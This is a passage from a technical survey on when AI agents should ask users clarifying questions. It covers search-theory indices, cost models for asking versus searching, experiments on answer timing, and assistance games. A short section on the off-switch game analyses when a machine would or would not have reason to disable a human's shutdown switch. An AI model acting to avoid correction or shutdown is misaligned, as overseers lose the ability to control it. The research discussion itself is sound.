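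Aouad and colleagues give the quick check an index of its own. Write T for its result, c_P for its cost and c_F for the cost of the full check. The index is the s that solves

E_T[ max( E[max(V − s, 0) | T] − c_F, 0 ) ] = c_P

The inner term is the expected gain from a full check after seeing T, and the searcher will skip that check if the gain is negative. For the job candidate, s is about 1.33, and the employer should stop if the fallback is worth more than that. A similar equation gives the fallback value at which the two kinds of interview are equally good, about 0.19. If the fallback is worth less than 0.19, the employer should go straight to the on-site interview. If it is worth between 0.19 and 1.33, the employer should start with the online interview.

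With several options, the searcher should stop exactly when the best value found is at least as high as every remaining index. Otherwise, if the highest index belongs to a full check, the searcher should do that check next. If it belongs to a quick check, the best action may depend on the other options, and finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard. In simulations with two to nine options, the paper's rules still identified the best action in more than 92% of situations on average.

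As with optional inspection, the searcher can do well by deciding in advance whether to start with the quick check or the full one for each option, then following the indices. The best such commitment achieves at least 63% of the optimum, and it came very close to the optimum in the simulations. Quick checks were most useful when there were many similar options. An assistant with a dozen comparable restaurants to suggest might therefore send one-line descriptions first, but with only two it might as well send the full details.

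### Stages with usable results

Vu and colleagues study checks done in stages, where some intermediate results are usable. Their example is a computer model that developers can train further or use as it is. If the candidates are independent, an index rule is still optimal.

When a result for one candidate changes the forecasts for others, the best place to start can even depend on whether an intermediate result can be kept. In one constructed example, two candidates depend on the same hidden fact. If the second candidate's intermediate result is usable, the best candidate to try first switches three times as the probability of that fact rises from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it is always best to start with the first candidate.

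The searcher can still recompute every index after each result, and Vu and colleagues show that the expected loss from doing so is at most 2Hε. Here H is the total number of stages at the start, and ε is an upper limit on how much one result is expected to change the value of having the other candidates available, at any point the search could reach. If the candidates are independent, ε and the loss are both zero.

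The bound can be very loose. For the dinner with three intents, H is 2 and ε is 1.9, because a reaction to plan A greatly changes the prospects of plan B. The bound is therefore 7.6, more than the usual place is worth. The actual loss from recomputing the indices is 0.3, the difference between starting with plan B and starting with plan A. For an assistant with only a few plausible intents, solving the dynamic program is safer than relying on the bound.

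Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, apply staged checks to AI agents that shop for people. An agent looking for a caterer makes a series of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the caterer is free that day and whether it can handle a guest's allergy. The caterers' results are independent given what earlier customers have reported, so an index rule is optimal. Suppose a suitable caterer is worth 100 and charges 60. The first check costs 1 and half of caterers pass, and the second costs 2 and 80% of those remaining pass. If there is nothing else to find out, the index is

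100 − 60 − 1/(0.5 × 0.8) − 2/0.8 = 35

The last two terms are the average amounts spent on each check per caterer that passes both. The agent starts with the caterer that has the highest index and keeps checking it until it fails a check or passes both. Passing the first check raises that caterer's index, so the agent has no reason to switch to another.

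## Ask now, look it up, or keep working

In the searches described so far, the agent only waits for answers between questions. An agent in the middle of a task usually has other options. The missing fact may be in old emails or order records, and some of the remaining work may not depend on it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for one or more agents that share a user. In its running example, an agent buying goods for a manager doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. It can look through earlier orders, ask the manager, or keep working by calculating what each supplier would charge.

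### A model with three options

In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of *independent work*, which doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can send its question at any point and keep searching or working until the user replies. If it finds the fact first, it withdraws the question. The user is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The task is complete when the agent has the fact and has finished the independent work.

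| Cost | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | Every period until the task is complete |
| Search | c | Every search |
| Notification fee | κ | When the agent sends a question |
| Answer fee | η | When the user answers |

Each question has two fees, one for the interruption (the notification fee) and one for the time the user spends replying. If the agent withdraws the question in time, only the notification fee applies.

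The records contain the fact with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α, and if they don't, every search fails. Each failure therefore makes it less likely that the fact is there at all. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the sixth only 2%.

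### When to stop searching

Wang and colleagues work through an example with these probabilities. They set w and η to 1 and c to 0.1, and assume that the user is available half the time and the agent has no independent work left.

Suppose it has already asked and the user is away. A successful search would save the answer fee and the rest of the wait, which averages 1/a = 2 periods. The agent should therefore search again if

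q(k)(η + w/a) > c

After four failures, the left side is 0.043 × 3 = 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for another search, so the agent should search again. After five failures, it is 0.07, so the agent should just wait.

Before the agent asks, a successful search also saves the notification fee, so the best time to ask depends on the size of that fee:

| Notification fee | Failed searches before asking | Further searches while the user is away, at most |
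|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 6 | 0 |

With a fee of up to about 1.6, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. With a fee of 60, it should make a sixth search before asking, because finding the fact would avoid the fee. If it had already asked, it would stop after five searches.

The model has only one set of records, but an agent that could look in several places also has to decide which are worth the expense. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study a system that ranks an agent's look-up tools by relevance and decides how far down the list to go. They prove that choosing by relevance alone can select the wrong tools when costs differ. Suppose the more relevant of two tools adds 0.6 to the expected value of the task and costs 6 units, the other adds 0.3 and costs 1 unit, and each unit of cost reduces the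 value by 0.2. Only the less relevant tool is worth using. In a test on customer-service tasks for a retailer, their method gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven tools. The agent completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The system chooses the tools before seeing any results, so unlike Wang and colleagues' agent, it can't change its plan after a failed search.

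### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Independent work might seem like a reason to put off a question, since the agent has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that it can have the opposite effect. Keep the same costs, set the notification fee at 1, and suppose that the records contain the fact half the time and one search is enough to find it if it is there. Their formulas give these expected total costs:

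| | No independent work | One unit of work | One unit of work, no searching after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | 3.10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Ask first | 3.30 | 3.55 | 4.00 |
| Best first step | Search | Ask | Search |
| Chance that the user has to answer | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The agent can work while it waits for the user's answer, but not while it searches. If it has one unit of work left and the user is available, it can finish in one period by asking first, but needs at least two if it searches first. An agent with no work left saves less time by asking first, and in half of cases a search saves it both fees.

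The last column is for systems in which the agent stops searching once it asks. The agent searches first there, because asking would give up the chance to find the fact in the records. Letting it keep searching and withdraw the question lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the user has to answer more often. On average, the task finishes 0.75 periods sooner and the agent spends 0.05 less on searches, while notification fees rise by 0.50 and answer fees by 0.25.

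The gain here is tiny, but the pattern also appears in more general cases. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. An evaluator therefore can't judge how well an agent uses someone's time just by counting its questions. The fees have to cover the whole burden on the user, including the stress found in the email experiment.

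OpenAI tells its models to look for missing facts before they ask the user. That suits a chat assistant whose turn ends when it asks a question. An agent that can keep searching after it asks may do better to ask first.

### Several agents, one user

People increasingly run several agents at once, so one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Wang and colleagues use a small example to show that no score calculated separately for each task can always determine which question the user should answer first.

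Three agents each need one fact and have no other work. The user is always available, a search costs 0.01, and each fee is 0.05. One search finds any fact that is in the records.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay cost per period | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the records contain the fact | 75% | 10% | 0% |

While the user answers one question, the other agents can search. The expected total costs are:

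| First question answered | Only A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only two tasks, the user should answer A first because it is more urgent. Adding C reverses the order:

A first: 5.5 + 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 7.65

B first: 5.5 + 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36

The 5.5 is the cost of delaying all three tasks by one period, and the 0.11 covers both fees and one search. The remaining terms are the expected cost of the tasks that are left: 0.6 for C alone, 2.2 for B and C, and 5.2 for A and C. If the user answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both still need an answer. If the user answers B first, A's agent finds its own fact three times out of four, and the user can move on to C.

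A score based only on a task's own figures can't work here, because each task's score would be the same in both situations, yet A must score higher than B when there are two tasks and lower when there are three. Weitzman's index doesn't have this problem because opening one box leaves the others as they were. Here the other agents keep searching while the user answers, and their success or failure changes how many questions are left.

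Such reversals seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues examined 3,942 random sets of three tasks. Adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2% of the sets and changed the best first choice in 0.8%.

### Putting a price on shared attention

Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues build an estimate from smaller problems. They calculate the lowest expected cost of each task by itself, Vᵢ, and of each pair of tasks that share the user, Vᵢⱼ. The difference

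Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

is the price of sharing. Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for the user, who is available half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent task waits two more periods on average because of the other, so Δ is 2. The estimate for a whole set of tasks adds the individual costs and all the pairwise prices:

V̂ = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Δᵢⱼ

In each period, the *pairwise coordination policy* compares possible combinations of questions, searches and work, and chooses the one with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss. For tasks A, B and C, it correctly puts B first, because at most two questions remain after the first answer and the estimate is exact for two.

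When no further search can succeed, the policy's total cost is at most twice the minimum. Wang and colleagues have no such general guarantee for cases where searching still helps. Because the policy considers agents in pairs, it can miss a bottleneck that involves more of them. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of work left and each needs an answer from a user who is always available. The user could answer any two of them in time, so every pairwise price starts at zero, but answering all twelve takes twelve periods. A version of the policy that postponed questions whenever the estimates were tied had a total cost of 163, compared with a minimum of 114. The recommended version breaks ties in favour of getting an answer, which avoids the problem in this example.

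Wang and colleagues compared the policy with simpler rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks:

| | Average cost above the minimum | Largest cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, but with all pairwise prices set to zero | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Finish the work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

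Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from planning each task well by itself. The pairwise prices matter more when there are more agents, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They can also make the policy worse if the inputs are wrong. When the policy underestimated the user's availability by 0.2, its average cost was 0.74% above the minimum with the prices and 0.53% above it without them.

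In another test, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, handled four purchases at a time with a scripted user. When the user was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, the pairwise prices saved 11% on average, though the results varied widely across the ten sets of purchases. A first search had a 24% chance of success and would save an agent at most 4.6, so it wasn't worth 1.5 to that agent alone. It was worth it for the group because a success also left the user free to answer another agent. At the same search cost, the prices made no difference when the user was always available.

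Agents in this model must obtain the missing fact before acting, however little harm a mistake would do. When deleting the backups was reversible, the best choice was to act on the more likely reading, but this model would require the agent to search or ask. It also assumes that every answer and record the agent gets is correct. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the option to guess and redo the work if necessary. Until someone does, a designer could roughly compare the model's expected cost of obtaining the fact with the expected loss from guessing.

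### How the value of an answer changes during a task

Working while waiting for an answer makes sense only if the work doesn't depend on that answer. An agent that writes a report in the wrong format while it waits will have to redo the report. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much answers are worth at different points in a task.

They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing from the instructions and ran each one under seven conditions. In one, the agent got the full instructions from the start, and in another it never got the missing information. In the other five, a message from the user supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment isolated the effect of timing. They did 6,048 runs with four models from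 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for one group of tasks, DeepSeek V3.2.

The missing information was of four types: the goal (such as the file format the user wanted), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or background context. The clearest effects came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require agents to use software tools. The figures are the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

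| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An early answer about the goal nearly doubled the success rate, but one that came halfway through the task made little difference. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how many of the agent's actions depend on the missing information. If a share C of its actions already rests on a wrong assumption, an answer can have at most 1 − C times its initial value. They expect this share to rise quickly for goals, which affect everything the agent does, and more slowly for inputs, which affect only some steps.

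They conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task, while answers about goals lose it after the first 10%. The MCP-Atlas figures give little support for that contrast. Between the 10% and 30% points, the gain over never getting an answer fell by about three quarters for both, from 0.38 to 0.10 for goals and from 0.13 to 0.03 for inputs.

Later answers also meant more wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, a set of longer office tasks, the share of actions before the answer that an agent with full instructions would not have taken rose from 0% for the earliest answers to 22% for the latest. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an agent may learn something useful from such actions. Even so, much of what agents do before they get an answer isn't independent work in Wang and colleagues' sense.

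### Are late answers worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues also claim that an answer of any type that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never getting one. Their own results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, contradict this:

| Missing information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
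| Input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

For all four types, agents did better with an answer at 70% or 90% than with none. Only the figure for context at 50% is below the no-answer figure. On MCP-Atlas, most of the figures for late answers are within 0.01 of the no-answer figure. Only inputs at 90% and context at 70% are clearly lower, and the MCP-Atlas context figures come from only five combinations of task and model.

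The SWE-Bench Pro groups are small too, with between 12 and 31 combinations each, so they don't prove that late answers help. But it would also be surprising in theory if late answers generally did harm, since an agent that chooses well can ignore an answer that comes too late to use. If late answers do harm, it is probably because agents handle them badly. In one case Gulati and colleagues describe, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. A designer could reduce this risk by having the agent check whether redoing the work is worthwhile before it changes anything.

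### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide when to ask during tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions per model. In the instructions, they warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one question | 52% | 23% | 0% |
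| Total questions | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Average point of the first question | 43% of the way through | 50% of the way through | – |

Even with that encouragement, one model never asked. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not describe current agents. Asking more often wasn't associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of their questions.

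Gulati and colleagues judge that the models asked about goals far too late. That may be true in general, but their standard for "too late" comes mostly from other tasks. On TheAgentCompany, agents that received the goal partway through succeeded 8% to 12% of the time, whenever it arrived, and agents that never received it succeeded 12% of the time. Most of these tasks were too hard for the agents even with full instructions, so the experiment could hardly detect any harm from asking late.

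### The value of waiting

Waiting can also help, because an agent may learn something as it works that makes the question unnecessary. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a related decision, in which a small language model can hand a problem to a stronger one while still writing its answer. This is only an analogy to asking a user, because the stronger model has no hidden intent to reveal. As it writes, the small model uses signals such as its confidence in each token to update its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

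In Shaikh's simulation, a small model can finish an answer alone or hand over to a stronger model. The small model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. A full answer takes 40 tokens, with a penalty of 0.002 for each token, 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for handing over. At the start, the expected penalty is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 for handing over and 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.48 for finishing alone. A model that compares only these two options will hand over, but it could also write a few more tokens, which adds almost no penalty, and then decide.

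| | Compares only handing over now and finishing alone | Optimal stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems handed over | 68% | 40% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| Cost of computing and handing over | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Total cost, including errors | 0.195 | 0.151 |

Under the short-sighted rule, the model hands over 62% of the problems after a single token. Under the optimal rule, it hands over before the last token only if its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold that rises from 2% to 8%. At the last token, the threshold jumps to 75% because the model can learn nothing more by waiting. If the model knew from the start which problems it would get wrong, its expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.148, so waiting for evidence works almost as well as perfect foresight.

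The saving comes from *option value*, economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. On average, the next token doesn't change the model's estimate, but it may shift the estimate enough to change the decision. Looking only one step ahead made the agent in the animal game ask too few questions, and here it makes the model ask for help too often. In both cases, the system decides before using information it could easily get.

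Waiting is only worthwhile if the penalty for it is small. When Shaikh raised the penalty for each token to 0.02, the best policy was to hand over almost immediately. The evidence also has to be reliable. In one simulation, 30% of the problems that the small model would get wrong produced the same signals as the ones it would get right. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over less often, even though it would have got just as many problems wrong on its own.

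Shaikh also tested two real models on 257 programming tasks. Handing over partway through reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than waiting for the small model to finish before deciding. This shows that stopping a failing attempt early saves computing power, but because the test used the same threshold throughout, it doesn't measure the option value of waiting.

When an agent is unsure what its user wants, the value of waiting to ask depends on whether the work can reveal the answer. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may find out by searching the database, and little of that effort is wasted. If it doesn't know whether the user wants a spreadsheet or a slide presentation, it can't find out from the data, and it may have to redo any formatting it does before asking. It should ask about the format immediately and look for the table while it waits for a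 reply.

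## The user as a partner: assistance games and corrections

In search theory, the user only answers questions, and each question carries a penalty. Real users also choose how to word a request, work on the task themselves, notice mistakes and tell the assistant to stop. These actions can reveal what they want, often without the assistant having to ask.

An *assistance game* models this wider exchange. The user and the assistant act in the same world and share one payoff, which depends on an intent that only the user knows.

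### The game

Two papers introduced the model under different names. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a user with a goal, such as cooking a dish or opening a folder. The assistant sees everything the user does but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) model a user who also plans around the assistant. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers what a person wants by watching them, then pursues the same thing for itself. But a robot that watches someone fetch coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

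At each step t, the world is in some state s, the user takes an action h and the assistant takes an action a. Both receive the payoff R(s, h, a; θ), where θ is the intent. They try to maximise the expected total

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count.

A designer can solve the game from the assistant's side by fixing a model of the user. Write π(h | s, θ) for the probability that a user with intent θ does h in state s. Whatever the user does, the assistant then revises its belief:

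b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(h | s, θ)

The dynamic program over beliefs can, in principle, solve the remaining planning problem, which has one hidden quantity. A clarifying question is one of many possible actions, and it makes the user's next action more informative without changing anything in the world.

Search theory covers the special case in which the user answers truthfully when asked and otherwise does nothing. In that case, the game reduces to the stopping equation for W(b).

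### What the wording of a request gives away

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a user with an attentive assistant shouldn't act as if they were alone. In their example, the user makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the user and a paperclip 0.49. A user working alone would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which are worth 1. But the assistant might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each are worth 50. Making one of each loses the user 0.02, but it can signal the assistant to make 50 of each, which gains about 4.

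The assistant has to understand such signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with a user and a robot assistant assembling blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape X needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while shape Y needs one beside it and one on top. Suppose the user wants X, but the assistant assigns that a probability of 0.2. The user then puts a block beside the stack.

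An assistant that assumes the user builds as if alone reasons that someone who wanted X would always make this move, and someone who wanted Y would make it half the time. The probability of X rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

so the assistant puts the last block on top and completes Y. The user had no way to prevent this, because starting on top would also have ruined X.

An assistant that reasons *pragmatically* considers what else the user could have done. A user who wanted Y could have put the block on top, which would have ruled out X. So a block beside the stack must mean X, and the assistant finishes the right shape.

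The same reasoning applies to requests in words. Suppose the agent on the company's server gives the older backups a probability of 0.7 before it considers the phrase "the old backups". Every user who means the older set would use that phrase, but only a third of those who mean the nightly copies would, because the rest would say "nightly". The phrase therefore raises the probability of the older set to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875, and the value of asking falls from 9 to 0.125 × 30 = 3.75.

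Silence can work in the same way. Suppose the agent announces which set it will delete and waits an hour. If a user who wanted the other set would object 80% of the time, an hour without an objection raises the agent's confidence from 70% to 92%. That is enough for a reversible deletion but short of the 95% it needs for a permanent one. If only half of such users would see the message and object, its confidence rises to 82%.

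### Asking only when the answer matters

Many systems learn what the user wants in one phase and act on it in another. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argue that an assistant should do both at once. In one of their examples, the assistant is baking a pie for a user who is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need dough, so it makes the dough and then waits to find out which filling she wants.

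In another example, some apples may have worms, and the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants bad apples in the compost or in the trash. It asks only if it finds a worm. If a task has 20 such contingencies, each with a 5% chance of arising, and each question carries a penalty of 1.5, the total penalty is 30 if the assistant asks about all of them in advance and averages 1.5 if it asks only about those that arise. Waiting to ask works best if the user is still available then and the answer doesn't affect work already done.

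An assistant that expects to learn more later also has a reason to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game in which the assistant learns the true payoff only after a delay. Until then, the best plan balances the expected payoff against the assistant's ability to pursue whichever aim turns out to be right. For example, an assistant might archive emails instead of deleting them.

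*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting under uncertainty in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One assistant picks a goal at random, weighted by its belief about the user's goal, and follows the best plan for it. The other takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, the second assistant kept both reachable. But in one puzzle where its belief was wrong, it failed, while the randomising assistant sometimes helped by accident.

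### Letting the user say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide. The plan's value to the person is V, which the machine doesn't know. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth E[max(V, 0)]. This is at least as much as either other option is worth, so the machine has no reason to disable the switch.

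For the permanent deletion, acting is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and letting the user veto the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The veto's gain of 6 over acting equals E[max(0 − V, 0)], the quantity used to decide whether to check a plan when inspection is optional and the fallback is worth 0. A full question gained 9 because a user who says no also identifies the right set, and deleting it adds another 0.3 × 10 = 3.

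This incentive depends on the assistant's uncertainty. An agent that wrongly thought it was 98% sure would estimate the gain from a veto at 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. If asking reduced the payoff by 1.5, it would go ahead without asking. The incentive also depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever set they want, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, so e must be below about 46% for deferring to be better than acting.

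### What each framework adds

| | Search theory | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can do | Answer a question | Word a request, answer, work, object, stay silent |
| Question cost | Always explicit | Whatever the designer puts in the payoff |
| When to stop asking | A threshold or an index in the solvable cases | Part of the overall plan |
| Exact solutions | Weitzman's problem and some extensions | Small games and special classes |
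| What the designer must supply | Payoffs, probabilities and costs | All of these and a model of how the user behaves |

The assistance game shows which kinds of evidence an assistant ignores if it learns only from answers. Search theory is more useful for deciding whether a particular question is worth 1.5, because it has a rule for that, whereas the game generally requires solving a very large planning problem. A designer can combine the two by using the user's wording and behaviour to form the assistant's belief about what the user wants, then calculating the question's value with the value-of-information formula.

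### When the user can correct a mistake

In many tasks, the assistant can act on its best guess and let the user correct it. Let k be the total cost of a correction, including the user's message, undoing the work, redoing it and the delay. The break-even formula then applies with k in place of D, so the assistant should ask only if

c < (1 − p)k

With p = 0.7 and c = 1.5:

| Cost of a correction, k | Expected loss from acting first | Loss from asking first | Better choice |
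|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Act |
| 30 | 9 | 1.5 | Ask |

The two are equal at k = 5, and the reversible deletion had k = 4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose agent plays a conversational version of the assistance game, make the comparison by simulating the corrections a user might give.

The formula assumes that the user notices every mistake. Suppose a correction carries a loss of 3, but an unnoticed mistake carries a loss of 30. Then acting first is better only if the user catches more than about 93% of mistakes. An assistant that relies on corrections should make its guess easy to see, for instance by stating which files it deleted.

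Checking takes effort even when the guess was right. If checking every result takes the user 0.7 of effort, and the user could skip the check by answering a question first, acting first loses 1.6 at k = 3, so the assistant should ask.

When a request has more than two possible readings, the choice between asking and acting depends on how much the user says when correcting a wrong attempt. Suppose four readings are equally likely, the assistant loses 1.5 for each wrong attempt, and it also loses 1.5 for asking a question that settles which reading is right. If the user only says "no", the assistant makes 1.5 wrong attempts on average and loses 2.25, so it should ask first. If the user says what they wanted instead, the assistant makes 0.75 wrong attempts on average and loses about 1.1, so it should act first.

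### Games that a computer can solve

Assistance games are very hard to solve in general. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is *PSPACE-complete*, even when every action has a predictable effect. Researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-hard puzzles such as the partition problem. But the proof uses cases that Fern and colleagues call pathological, in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information.

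Fern and colleagues then study an easier game in which the assistant suggests the user's next step. A correct suggestion earns 1 point, and the user ignores a wrong one without penalty. The assistant suggests the step it considers most probable. They prove that, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, it misses on average at most as many points as there are bits of entropy in its initial belief about the goal.

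The reason is easiest to see when the goal fully determines the user's steps. If the suggestion is wrong, the step the user takes had a probability of at most one half, because the suggested step was at least as probable. Seeing that step therefore at least doubles the probability of the true goal. A probability that starts at 1 in 100 can double at most six times without exceeding 1, so the assistant makes at most six wrong suggestions. Unlike in the backup example, every mistake here causes the same loss, so entropy is a good measure of the total loss, and the assistant never needs to ask.

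Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify another class of games that is easy to solve. In these games, each intent has its own best first move for the user, and making that move sacrifices no payoff. The pragmatic assistant therefore knows the intent after one move, and the resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game. The time to compute them grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves each side has. The demonstration covers only the two-shape example, and the optimality proof assumes perfectly rational players. Requests in words often fall outside this class because being specific takes effort, so users with different intents send the same short message, which is exactly when clarifying questions are useful.

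Users and assistants may also have to learn what each other's signals mean. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the user has a preference, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both see the payoff. The benchmark is the best fixed code, a rule that specifies the user's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action.

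The number of possible codes is enormous, but each response added to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already large. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to give fast methods whose average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best code's. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

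After T rounds, the shortfall from that 63% shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), or to T^(−1/2) if the two sides agree in advance on a way for the user to spell out new instructions. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without such an agreement and 0.01 with one, so a shared language helps a lot. The guarantee also requires the user to follow a particular learning method. Few people would do so, which means an assistant can't expect this performance with its users, even though a pair could achieve it.

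### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. The user wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and the assistant can't see the plan. Either player can move, place a block or break one. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes it further away.

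PPO, a standard learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the user's next action. The system uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, as chess programs do, and learns from the results. In the same test, it built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated user's work from 200 actions to 158.

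Laidlaw and colleagues then trained the assistant with a more realistic simulated user and compared it with one that learned to imitate an expert human helper:

| | No assistant | Imitation of an expert | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by the simulated user | 245 | 241 | 179 |
| Share of the house the assistant built | – | 2.9% | 26.0% |
| Share of the house completed | 90.0% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
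| Helpfulness rated by real people, out of 5 | – | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The same people rated an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, so it might do better with more data.

The assistant's handling of corrections impressed participants. In one case, it built the walls too high, the user broke a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. This behaviour follows from treating the user's action as evidence about the whole plan; nobody had programmed it.

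The game has no messages, so the assistant couldn't ask questions. The results show that an assistant can learn from actions and corrections in a large game, but they don't show when it should ask. In Minecraft, removing a wrong block takes one action, so k is small and acting first is usually right. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, with chat messages as the actions, and expect this to reward clarifying questions.

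### When the model of the user is wrong

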